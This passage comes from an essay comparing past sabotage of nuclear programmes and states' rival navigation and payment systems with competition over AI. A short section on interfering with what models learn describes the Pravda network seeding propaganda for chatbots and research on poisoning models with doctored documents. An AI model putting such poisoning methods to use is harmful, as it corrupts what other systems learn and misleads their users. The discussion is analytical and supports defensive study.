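The Allies needed four operations over 15 months to cut off the supply of heavy water from a single Norwegian plant. Kurt Diebner, a leader of the German nuclear project, later blamed that loss for the project's failure to get a reactor running. But the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb was too far off to affect the war, so the raids probably delayed a reactor more than a weapon. The raids also couldn't widen the war, because it already covered much of the world.

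### Osiraq

Israel's raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor on 7 June 1981 looked much more decisive. Eight aircraft took less than two minutes to destroy the reactor, which had not yet started operating, and all of them returned home. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), doubts that there was much for the attack to delay. Even a very advanced bomb needs about 5 kg of plutonium, and estimates of what the reactor could make in a year ranged from 1 kg (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel). Iraq would also have had to divert the plutonium in secret, moving radioactive rods about 1,200 times for a single bomb at a site where French technicians worked every day. France could have stopped supplying fuel as soon as the technicians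 noticed.

After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It also became secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly so that inspectors could confirm that the old reactor was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere.

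Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". The attack also forced Iraq to switch to a harder and slower way of making a bomb. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, quotes her description of the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". The new programme was also very inefficient, but within ten years Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon.

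Jeremy Tamsett, who in Reiter's view makes the best case for the raid, argues that it pushed Iraq into uranium enrichment, and that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because it couldn't solve the problems it ran into there. Reiter replies that Iraq wouldn't have had a bomb by then anyway, because it hadn't finished designing a weapon of either kind. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by about 1993 or 1994.

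Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer make the stronger case, though some of the evidence comes from Iraqi scientists who contradict one another. One of them said Saddam had told his scientists in 1979 to build a bomb, so he might have expanded the programme later even without the raid.

The raid didn't start a wider war. Iraq was already fighting Iran, and Libya, which hoped to bomb Israel's Dimona plant in revenge, found no partners. Bombing didn't end the Iraqi programme either. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft missed some nuclear facilities because Washington didn't know where they were or that they existed. United Nations inspectors found and dismantled the programme after Iraq lost the war.

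### Syria and Kahuta

Israel's bombing of a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 comes closest to a clean success. The reactor, which North Korea had helped to build, wasn't yet operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate, and isn't known to have started again. Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's government to ignore. But civil war broke out in 2011 and might have ended the project anyway.

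*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why Syria and Iraq might have reacted differently from other countries. A state with little nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find another supplier. A state that can already make its own nuclear fuel can rebuild faster, and has officials and scientists who want to. States in between could go either way. She offers this as a hypothesis, and Iraq doesn't fit it neatly. Iraq needed foreign help to replace the reactor it had lost, but it had oil money and a leader who wanted a bomb.

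India chose not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Pakistan went on to build a nuclear bomb, which it tested in 1998. Indira Gandhi considered a raid in 1982 and 1984, and her son Rajiv did in 1986 and 1987, both with possible Israeli help. Fuhrmann thinks a raid might well have led to war. But A. Q. Khan, who had run Kahuta, also supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so the harm from India's restraint spread far beyond South Asia. In 1988, however, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they still exchange lists of them every January.

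### Stuxnet

Iran's Natanz plant used centrifuges based on Khan's designs to enrich uranium by spinning it very fast. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, damaged many of the centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it.

Estimates of how far Stuxnet set back Iran's enrichment programme vary widely. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, calculated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated the delay at 18 months to two years, but that some experts inside and outside the government were more sceptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka used inspectors' figures to argue that Iran had become better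 at enriching uranium while Stuxnet was supposed to be holding it back.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because sabotage can slow a programme that is still growing. The official estimate compares Iran's actual progress with the progress it would have made without the sabotage, which nobody could observe, and it came from a government with reason to think well of the operation. Barzashka's figures are easier to check, but they can't rule out that the programme would have grown faster otherwise.

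Iran replaced the broken machines and had about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013. American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and for a 2012 attack that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. Many analysts saw these attacks as retaliation, but no war followed.

Diplomacy did more to shrink Iran's nuclear programme. Under a 2015 agreement, the country put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. Inspectors were still certifying that it was complying when the United States withdrew in 2018.

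Sabotage resumed as the agreement fell apart. The Citizen's *From Osirak to Natanz* reports experts' estimate that an explosion at Natanz in July 2020 set Iran back by at least a year. Within days of another explosion in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and close to weapons grade.

### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day war and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards, they estimated it would take about nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

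Both ends of the estimate moved by about six months. The agencies were estimating how long Iran would need once its leaders decided to build a bomb, so this isn't quite the same as a six-month delay. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and there is no public evidence that its leaders have decided to build one. The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after two months of a second war, partly because American aircraft had mostly attacked conventional forces.

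Iran also still seems to have its most important material, the uranium it enriched to 60%. Before the 2025 strikes it had about 440 kg, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks (Ynet, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026), so Iran could move it without heavy equipment. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that the uranium was still unaccounted for in November 2026.

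The strikes also ended most outside monitoring of Iran's nuclear program. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, they still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had not let them back into any of the sites bombed in 2025.

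Israel also killed leading Iranian nuclear scientists, which may have set Iran back further than the estimates suggest. The former inspector David Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." But researchers at Georgia Tech collected nearly 100 cases of attacks on scientists between 1944 and 2025, and concluded that such attacks may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and could make a country want nuclear weapons more.

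The conflict widened after the 2025 strikes. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop Iran's nuclear programme, although the White House had said the earlier strikes "obliterated" its facilities. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reports that a truce in April led to a preliminary peace deal by mid-June. Fighting resumed in July. That month, American intelligence analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). The nuclear programme was only one cause of the war, so the 2025 strikes were not solely to blame for it.

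Iran's leaders might conclude that they should have built a bomb sooner. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that being close to a weapon didn't deter attacks on Iran, and that between 2023 and 2025 the country became less secure as its capability grew. Braut-Hegghammer warned in 2011 that an attack could lead Iran to get a bomb sooner. By late 2026 there was no public sign of one, but inspectors were shut out, so this is only weak evidence that she was wrong.

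### Iran's strikes on Gulf data centres

Iran responded to the 2026 attack partly by striking data centres. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, the second day of the war, starting fires and knocking out banking apps across the region. Drones also damaged Amazon's facilities in Bahrain that month.

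Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, gives Amazon's account of the damage. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting caused water damage. Amazon divides its UAE operation into three zones so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. On 15 September it announced that it couldn't restore data held only in one of those zones. The Bahrain operation was effectively offline, with damage in several zones. Most customers had restarted in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

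Iran said it hit the Bahrain site again with cruise missiles on 21 July. Nobody had independently confirmed this when TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared the next day. But two weeks later, CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) listed the site among at least five data centres, including one in Iran, that Iran and the United States had attacked.

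So far the strikes seem to have made the Gulf states' plans to become the world's third centre for AI, after the United States and China, riskier and more expensive without ending them. CNN reports that insurance for data centres has become much more expensive, that some insurers won't cover certain risks, and that some of their clients are reconsidering whether to build. But the Gulf governments still have plenty of money and remain committed to AI, and Amazon says it is replacing the damaged equipment.

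It is unclear whether these were attacks on AI. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, and in July they added that it provided cloud services for military intelligence. Amazon does have a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Responsible Statecraft also cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in the war. Neither the contract nor these reports show that the damaged buildings were used for any of this work.

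Economic pressure was probably another motive. Iran was also attacking its neighbours' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions, and data centres were expensive targets that cheap drones could reach. Iran called the July strike retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin.

The best evidence that Iran was thinking about AI is its choice of other targets. The Guards published a list of 29 technology sites, including some belonging to Nvidia, and threatened Stargate UAE, the giant AI data centre planned for Abu Dhabi. But their accusation against the American companies they threatened was that they helped military operations against Iran. They didn't complain that America would soon dominate the world through AI, or object to the values of American models.

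The attacks are therefore best understood as strikes on military support that also had an economic purpose. They aren't an example of MAIM, and there is no sign that they slowed any American model's development. They weaken one reason for expecting restraint, which was Delaney's view that physical attacks on another country's civilian data centres would break sharply with existing norms. Two governments have now carried out such attacks.

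Joining the leader's alliance also carries a risk. To get American chips, the Emirati company G42 had to phase out Huawei's hardware. It then became one of only two non-American firms on Iran's list.

### Interfering with what models learn

A group that can't reach a data centre may still be able to influence the model inside it. The Pravda network is a collection of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that the material is mainly intended for AI.

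NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect. About 5% of the answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on questions with little other material available. The researchers think these answers resulted from gaps in the available information and see little evidence of successful manipulation.

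Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting, and some of its prompts assumed the claims were true or asked for help spreading them. Its result is better evidence of what happens when someone seeks out these stories than of what happens in ordinary use.

Neither test shows that Russia changed what a model learned in training, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and may have found the claims there. If a chatbot cites a Pravda article, its developer can block the site without retraining the model. Waight and colleagues provide better evidence that propaganda can influence training, since they measured how adding state media to a model's training data changed its answers. China's government has an advantage over the Pravda network because it controls so much of what people publish in Chinese, while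 the network has to compete with the rest of the web in most of its languages.

Larger models aren't necessarily safer. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting a particular fault took roughly the same number of doctored documents in larger models as in smaller ones. The fault was harmless, and planting it is much easier than making a model favour another country's values.

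Even so, this is the only kind of interference discussed here that could change an AI's values without damaging the AI. It is also cheap, and no government has treated it as a reason for war.

### When sabotage delays and when it provokes

| Case | Setback | What the target did next | Did the conflict widen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–44 | Months at a time, then loss of the supply | Repaired the plant, then tried to move the heavy water | Already a world war |
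| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed, from none to 15 years | Expanded the programme and hid it | No |
| Kahuta, 1980s | No attack | Built a bomb | No |
| Syria, 2007 | Apparently permanent | Cleared the ruins | No |
| Stuxnet | Disputed, from very little to two years | Replaced the machines and added more | Cyberattacks |
| Iran, since 2025 | About six months | Shut out inspectors | Yes |

Delays were longest when the target depended on one site that it couldn't easily replace. In the cases that look like lasting successes, other events also prevented recovery. Germany lost the Second World War, Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept inspectors, and Syria collapsed into civil war. An attacker with no plan for using the extra time may face the same problem again, as Israel and the United States did in Iran.

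Attacks seem most likely to provoke a state that has the money and skill to rebuild and whose leaders conclude that only a deterrent will protect them. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* applies the political scientist Scott Silverstone's "preventive war paradox" to Osiraq. Under this paradox, a raid can succeed militarily and still leave the attacker less secure. Secrecy may help avoid this, since Syria could ignore a raid that nobody claimed, but Iran responded to unclaimed sabotage too. A great power with a leading AI industry would resemble Iran much more than Syria, because it would have many sites, its own experts and good reasons to continue.

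The attacks on Iraq and Iran also left outsiders knowing less about what the targets were doing. That would be especially dangerous in an AI race, where rivals already struggle to tell an ordinary data centre from one built to achieve dominance.

A six-month setback could matter much more in AI than it did in Iran. If Wildeford and Delaney are right about how short America's lead is, a delay that long could let China catch up, but only if China's own projects escaped retaliation.

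An AI model is also much easier to copy than a reactor. If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying any one copy of a model, and each attempt is independent, the chance of destroying every copy is 35% when there are ten and about 0.003% when there are a hundred. Nobody could destroy every downloaded copy of Qwen, and an attack on Alibaba would not change the values of the copies already in use.

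Computing power is harder to replace than a model file. An attack on a company's training data centres could delay its next model and leave too few chips to run the current one for millions of people. Sabotage therefore threatens a closed system at the frontier much more than an open model that dominates because everybody uses it. Even the closed system would probably survive if its owner kept backups elsewhere. The attacker would gain some time but would also alert the owner to the need for better protection.

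## What excluded states built in navigation and payments

Russia, China and the European Union have all depended on systems that another government could deny them. They responded by building their own systems rather than going to war. Their satellite navigation systems succeeded, and an ordinary phone can now use satellites from all three as well as from the United States. In international payments, the Russian and Chinese alternatives still fall well short of the original.

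### Who built a rival to GPS, and why

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver calculates where it is from how long signals from several satellites took to arrive. The clocks must be extremely accurate, because an error of a billionth of a second can put the result off by 30 centimetres, according to Le Roux and Coustal (2016) in *Europe's own satnav, Galileo, due to go live*.

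The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) for its own use. It launched the first satellite in 1978 and had a complete set of 24 by 1993. President Reagan promised civilians access in the 1980s, but the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. *BeiDou* (Millner, Maksim and Huhmann, 2022), a survey of the four global systems, says this added errors of 50 metres horizontally and 100 metres vertically. President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and in 2007 the Pentagon said its future satellites wouldn't have the feature. Other governments still had only America's word that the signal would be available in a crisis.

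The Soviet Union began work on its own system, GLONASS, in 1976, mainly for military use. Russia completed it in 1996 and then let it decay. According to a Russian presentation published by UNOOSA, the United Nations office for space, only six or seven satellites were working in 2002, and the system was usable 18% of the time. Russia had 24 working again by 2011. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *GLONASS Program for 2021–2030* (2021) puts the cost at $3.2 billion for 2002–2011 and $5.1 billion for 2012–2020. RIA Novosti's *Russia May Spend Almost $12 bln on Glonass in 2012-2020* (2012) gives a much higher figure for the later period, but much of the gap may be because the rouble lost more than half its value against the dollar between the two reports.

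Russia owned its satellites but was not fully independent, because Western electronics originally made up 80% of the newer models. Sanctions imposed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 delayed production for years. By January 2021, 15 of the 28 satellites in orbit were past their seven-year warranty. National AI projects that run on Nvidia's chips have the same weakness.

Europe had less to fear because the United States, which owned GPS, was its main ally. But the US and Russian militaries controlled GPS and GLONASS, and neither country guaranteed uninterrupted service. In December 1999 the European Commission approved a civilian system, Galileo, with a budget of up to €2.95 billion and a completion date of 2008. Private investors didn't come forward, so taxpayers paid for all of it. Galileo began service in December 2016, after more than €10 billion had been spent. The Commission expected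 it to add some €90 billion to the EU's economy over 20 years. The EU didn't expect an American attack, so its dependence on foreign systems and the expected economic gain explain Galileo better than Walt's balance-of-threat theory does.

China's armed forces wanted to rely less on GPS. Millner and colleagues trace the Chinese system, BeiDou, to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, when a GPS disruption made the Chinese military lose track of missiles it had fired. The crisis can't be the whole explanation, because China Services Info's *China's BeiDou Navigation Satellite System* dates the project's start to 1994. BeiDou covered China from 2000, the Asia-Pacific region from 2012 and the whole world from 2018. Ehret (2020) reports in *China launches final satellite to complete rival to GPS* that China had spent about $10 billion by the time it launched the last satellite in June 2020. China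 kept building BeiDou even though Russia had agreed in 2000 to let it use GLONASS, including for guided weapons.

### The dispute over Galileo's signals

Washington's main technical objection to Galileo was that it might use the same part of the radio spectrum as the M-code, a new encrypted signal for American forces. In a war, the United States planned to rely on the M-code while jamming civilian navigation signals so that an enemy couldn't use them. If Galileo and the M-code overlapped, American forces couldn't jam Galileo without also jamming their own signal.

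In December 2001, the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to several European defence ministers asking them to keep Galileo out of the M-code's spectrum. According to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001), the EU's transport commissioner, Loyola de Palacio, complained that American pressure against the project had increased since 11 September. European governments postponed their decision on Galileo, then approved it in March 2002.

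The United States and Europe settled their dispute over Galileo's signals in 2004. Europe had wanted an open signal that would give its users the most accurate positions possible, but the Americans said it would interfere with the M-code (Times Higher Education, 2004, describes the deadlock that February). Europe accepted a different signal, and future GPS satellites would use a compatible version of it. According to European Sources Online's *EU and US reach agreement over Galileo satellite*, the United States dropped its demand for a veto over Galileo's future signals. It also supplied tightly controlled atomic clocks. AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007) calls this part of the "undisclosed horse trading" and says neither side could pass the other's technology to third parties without permission, a condition possibly aimed at partners such as China.

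An EU spokesman said after the deal that the Americans "cannot decide to jam our system." But the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2004) says that Galileo's signals would not harm the "navigation warfare capabilities" of American and NATO forces, which presumably include jamming. The United States seems to have given Europe a political assurance while keeping the technical ability to jam Galileo. Even so, Europe won concessions from a much stronger ally before launching any Galileo satellites.

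### China's move from partner to rival

China joined Galileo in 2003 and promised €200 million, nearly all to be spent inside China, according to SpaceNews. The EU then refused China a seat, for security reasons, on the body that owned and supervised the system. By 2007 it had shut China out of major decisions. Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* quotes the European representative of a Chinese state space company: "we were invited, and then we were uninvited."

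Accounts differ on who ended the partnership. Millner and colleagues say the EU agreed to end China's involvement after the United States objected. *China puts final satellite into orbit to try to rival GPS network* (Woo, Lee and Qian, 2020) says China pulled out to concentrate on BeiDou. Both could be true. China started the second generation of BeiDou in 2004, a year after joining Galileo, so it had an alternative under way before the partnership ended. But the space analyst Eric Hagt said in *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (The Christian Science Monitor, 2009) that Europe's treatment of China "really moved the Chinese schedule ahead."

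China then chose for BeiDou the frequency that Galileo planned to use for its encrypted government service, so European forces couldn't jam the Chinese signal in a war without jamming their own. Europe had nearly done the same to the United States, and Hagt wondered whether China's choice was payback. Shen Dingli, a security expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said Europe would have to offer compensation, and that China would not give up the frequency if it offered unique military advantages. Several rounds of talks made little progress, and both systems went into service. Europe may have ended up worse off by giving China a share and then taking it back than if it had never offered one, because it now had a competitor with a grievance.

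### How phones came to use all four systems

Users never had to choose between these systems. A navigation receiver only picks up signals, so it can use BeiDou without anyone's permission and without giving up GPS. Using more satellites improves positioning, especially between tall buildings that block much of the sky. Garmin and many phone makers combined GPS with GLONASS from 2011. Qualcomm and Samsung brought out phones that also used BeiDou in 2013, and phones that used Galileo followed in 2016. The number of phones able to receive Galileo reached a billion in 2019.

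Latecomers could benefit from their own navigation systems without displacing GPS. When China finished BeiDou in 2020, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell doubted that it would supplant GPS within 10 or even 20 years. But China mainly needed a signal that would still be available if America withdrew its own. It also gained a satellite navigation industry, with output worth 1.33 trillion yuan (about $195 billion) in 2025, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

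BeiDou offers a two-way service that may worry foreign users, because ground stations calculate the user's position and the Chinese government can see it. Phones that only receive the satellites' signals don't reveal the user's position.

### SWIFT and weaponized interdependence

A bank paying another bank abroad has to send it an instruction that both trust. SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative based near Brussels, carries these instructions but doesn't move the money. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it by 2016.

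*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a network like this gives power to governments that did nothing to build it. Banks prefer the network that other banks already use, so traffic increasingly passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what goes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Farrell and Newman call using a network in either way "weaponized interdependence."

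The United States first used SWIFT for surveillance. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury secretly subpoenaed SWIFT's records and searched them for terrorist financing. SWIFT found the subpoenas especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia.

Iran experienced the chokepoint effect in 2012. An American campaign group urged SWIFT to expel Iranian banks, and a Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving them. In March, the EU banned SWIFT from serving the banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnecting them was one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement. After President Trump abandoned that agreement in 2018, the EU opposed a second expulsion, but SWIFT cut off important Iranian banks under threat of American sanctions.

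Germany's foreign minister responded by calling for European payment channels that Washington couldn't block. Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 to handle trade with Iran. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. The Europeans built Galileo despite American objections, but they couldn't make companies risk their access to the American market by using INSTEX.

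After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks and later added more. Komersant Ukrainian's *Russia without SWIFT* (2025) cites Ukraine's foreign intelligence service as reporting that Russian SWIFT traffic fell by 55.5% in 2022 to 70 million messages, which implies about 157 million in 2021, and had dropped to 18 million by 2024. The service has an obvious reason to stress Russia's isolation, but its figures show that the isolation wasn't complete, with 8 million messages sent in the first half of 2025.

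### What SPFS and CIPS have achieved

Russia's central bank created its own messaging system, SPFS, in 2014, when Western politicians were first discussing Russia's expulsion from SWIFT. By January 2024, it had 159 foreign participants from 20 countries, according to www1.ru (2024), a Russian news site. That number equals about 1.4% of SWIFT's membership.

It is hard to tell how far SPFS has grown since. The central bank has hidden the list of participants since April 2022 (Interfax, 2025), and members have good reason to want secrecy, because the US Treasury warned foreign banks in November 2024 that joining could expose them to sanctions. In October 2026, the Kremlin official Maxim Oreshkin told President Putin that Russian banks and their foreign partners already process international payments without Western systems, according to *Russia Showcases Payment Systems Operating Beyond Western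 Control* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Forbes' *США хотели прижать Россию — и поплатились* (2026), which a Russian site published in translation, argues that the cut-off failed to put the pressure on the Kremlin that Washington expected. Russia has plainly found ways to keep trading, but it can also pay in yuan or go through banks in friendly countries, so its continued trade doesn't prove that SPFS has replaced SWIFT.

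Russia replaced foreign payment systems much more easily at home than abroad. Visa and Mastercard dominated the Russian card market when they announced their withdrawal in March 2022. By May 2026 their share was below 17%, according to Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026). The Russian government can make Russian banks and shops accept its national card, Mir, but it can't make banks in other countries, such as Turkey, accept it.

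China has a better chance because so many countries trade with it. Its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which opened in 2015, settles payments in yuan, so unlike SWIFT it moves money. In 2024, it handled 8.2 million transactions worth 175 trillion yuan ($24.5 trillion), according to *Turning Chinese* (Light, 2025). The daily average reached a record 920.5 billion yuan in March 2026 and fell to 674 billion in May, still 5% more than a year earlier. FXC Intelligence (2026) links the March surge to the war with Iran, which reportedly increased demand for yuan to pay for oil and Iranian tolls in the Strait of Hormuz.

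CIPS had 1,766 participants at the end of 2025, according to *Cross-border payment system gains more ground on surging global demand* (Zhou, 2026). By the end of August 2026, membership had grown to 1,853, including 211 with a direct connection, and nearly 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions were making payments through the system, according to *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026) in Economic Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

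CIPS still relies on SWIFT messaging for a large proportion of its transactions, according to FXC Intelligence. The yuan accounts for less than 3% of payments through SWIFT, against 51% for the dollar. The yuan's share understates its use because it excludes payments made outside SWIFT, but counting them would still leave the yuan far behind the dollar.

### Why a payment network is harder to replace

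The Galileo satellite navigation system is just as useful to a ship's captain no matter how many other ships use it, but a payment network is useless to a bank until at least one of its partners joins.

A simple count shows how much this favours the incumbent. A network with *n* members has

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

possible pairs of members who could pay each other. SWIFT's 11,000 institutions form about 60 million pairs, and CIPS's 1,853 participants about 1.7 million. CIPS therefore has 17% as many members as SWIFT but less than 3% as many connections. The count is unfair to CIPS in some ways. A few huge banks matter more than thousands of small ones, many smaller banks pay through a participant without joining, and a company that only trades with China may need nothing else. But it does explain why a new network is a poor substitute for so long.

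Banks can belong to two payment networks, just as phones can use four satellite systems. But a bank has little reason to pay for a second network until its partners join, and they have the same reason to wait. As Farrell and Newman point out, a challenger has to persuade many users to move together, even if its product is better. The United States can also threaten banks that move, but it has no comparable way to punish everyone whose phone uses BeiDou.

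| System | Trigger | Years to a working substitute | Cost | Independence gained | Conflict along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS | Military rivalry with the United States | 20, then 9 to rebuild it | $8.3 billion for 2002–2020 | High, but with Western parts | Sanctions delayed new satellites |
| Galileo | Reliance on foreign military systems | 17 | Over €10 billion | High | Signal dispute with the United States, settled in 2004 |
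| BeiDou | Chinese military's reliance on GPS | 18 for the region, 24 for the world | About $10 billion | High | Signal dispute with the EU |
| SPFS | Threat of expulsion from SWIFT | Not yet one abroad after 12 | No reliable figure | High at home, low abroad | American threats against members |
| CIPS | Wish to spread the yuan and rely less on foreign systems | Only a partial one after 11 | No reliable figure | Partial | Little so far |

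The missing cost figures matter less than they might seem to. Payment messaging software costs much less than a fleet of satellites, and no state can get 11,000 members to join willingly just by spending money.

### Where the likeness to AI fails

In both cases, dominance came from wide use. A hosted AI model gives its owner's government the same two powers as SWIFT, the power to cut users off (a chokepoint) and the power to watch them (a panopticon). The United States used the first in June 2026, when its order took Fable 5 away from foreigners. The second could be very effective because users type their plans and problems into these systems.

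In one way, AI should be easier to replace than SWIFT. A Brazilian lawyer can get good answers from a Brazilian model even if nobody else uses it, and a developer can split questions between two companies' models. In this respect, AI is more like navigation than payments. A dominant AI could become harder to replace if popular models improve by learning from their users, as Farrell and Newman say Google's services did, or if companies' AI agents come to rely on a single firm's network to deal with one another.

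A late start matters more in AI than it did in navigation. Galileo began service 23 years after the Americans completed GPS, and it still worked well. Once a receiver can find its position to within a metre, most people have little use for anything better, so a latecomer can reach the same goal. AI has no obvious point beyond which improvement stops being useful. If two countries' systems both double in capability every year, one that starts two years late will stay a quarter as capable, and it will fall further behind if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's research. A country that began its AI in 2026 and took as long as the EU took over Galileo would have it in service in 2043.

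GPS also gave the United States no way to stop others from catching up, and BeiDou did not threaten to put China in charge of the world. Washington disliked the prospect of Chinese missiles that didn't need GPS, but it could tolerate them. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence that a leading state would tolerate a rival project about to match its own decisive AI, which is the situation Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous.

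Finally, GPS and SWIFT don't express moral views. GPS gives soldiers and hikers the time regardless of how they use it. Governments used SWIFT to enforce their own policies through sanctions, but the software itself had no values built into it. Russia, China and the EU objected to who controlled these systems, so their experience is useful evidence of how states respond to dependence, but weak evidence of how people respond to an AI that expresses opinions they reject. It was also clear what a substitute for GPS had to do, whereas a country that builds an AI to express its own values first has to decide what those values are, and its citizens may not agree.

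## How communities and political factions inside a country respond

People who lose the argument over their own country's AI can vote, sue, stop using the system, build a small system of their own, or find a government or a billionaire to act for them. They can't launch satellites as some states can, and few can afford a frontier model. No armed group has yet rebelled over an AI's values.

### The order against "woke AI"

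American conservatives had long complained that chatbots lean left, and Barmettler's tests of 66 models suggest the complaint had some basis. After Donald Trump returned to office, they could use the government's buying power. On 23 July 2025 he signed Executive Order 14319, telling an audience in Washington that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

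In his executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump complains of one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

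Trump's order is milder than its title. He writes that the government should be hesitant to regulate models sold to private customers. Developers may build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can easily see them, and can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's specification or standing instructions. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems. But if an agency cancels a contract because a company hasn't fixed a breach, the company must pay to remove the model.

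Deciding what counts as neutral is difficult. The only ideology the order names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it defines to include the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism. Officials might disagree about whether a model that summarised research on racial discrimination in hiring was truthful or dogmatic.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies also had to review existing contracts and, by 11 March 2026, adopt new internal procedures. Little public evidence so far shows that the order or the instructions have changed a model's answers. They could still affect people who never deal with the government, because a developer may find it cheaper to change one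 model than to maintain two.

A faction keeps this kind of influence only while it holds office. The Trump administration's 2025 rules on buying AI replaced those of the previous administration (Department of Energy, 2026), and the next president could replace them in turn.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

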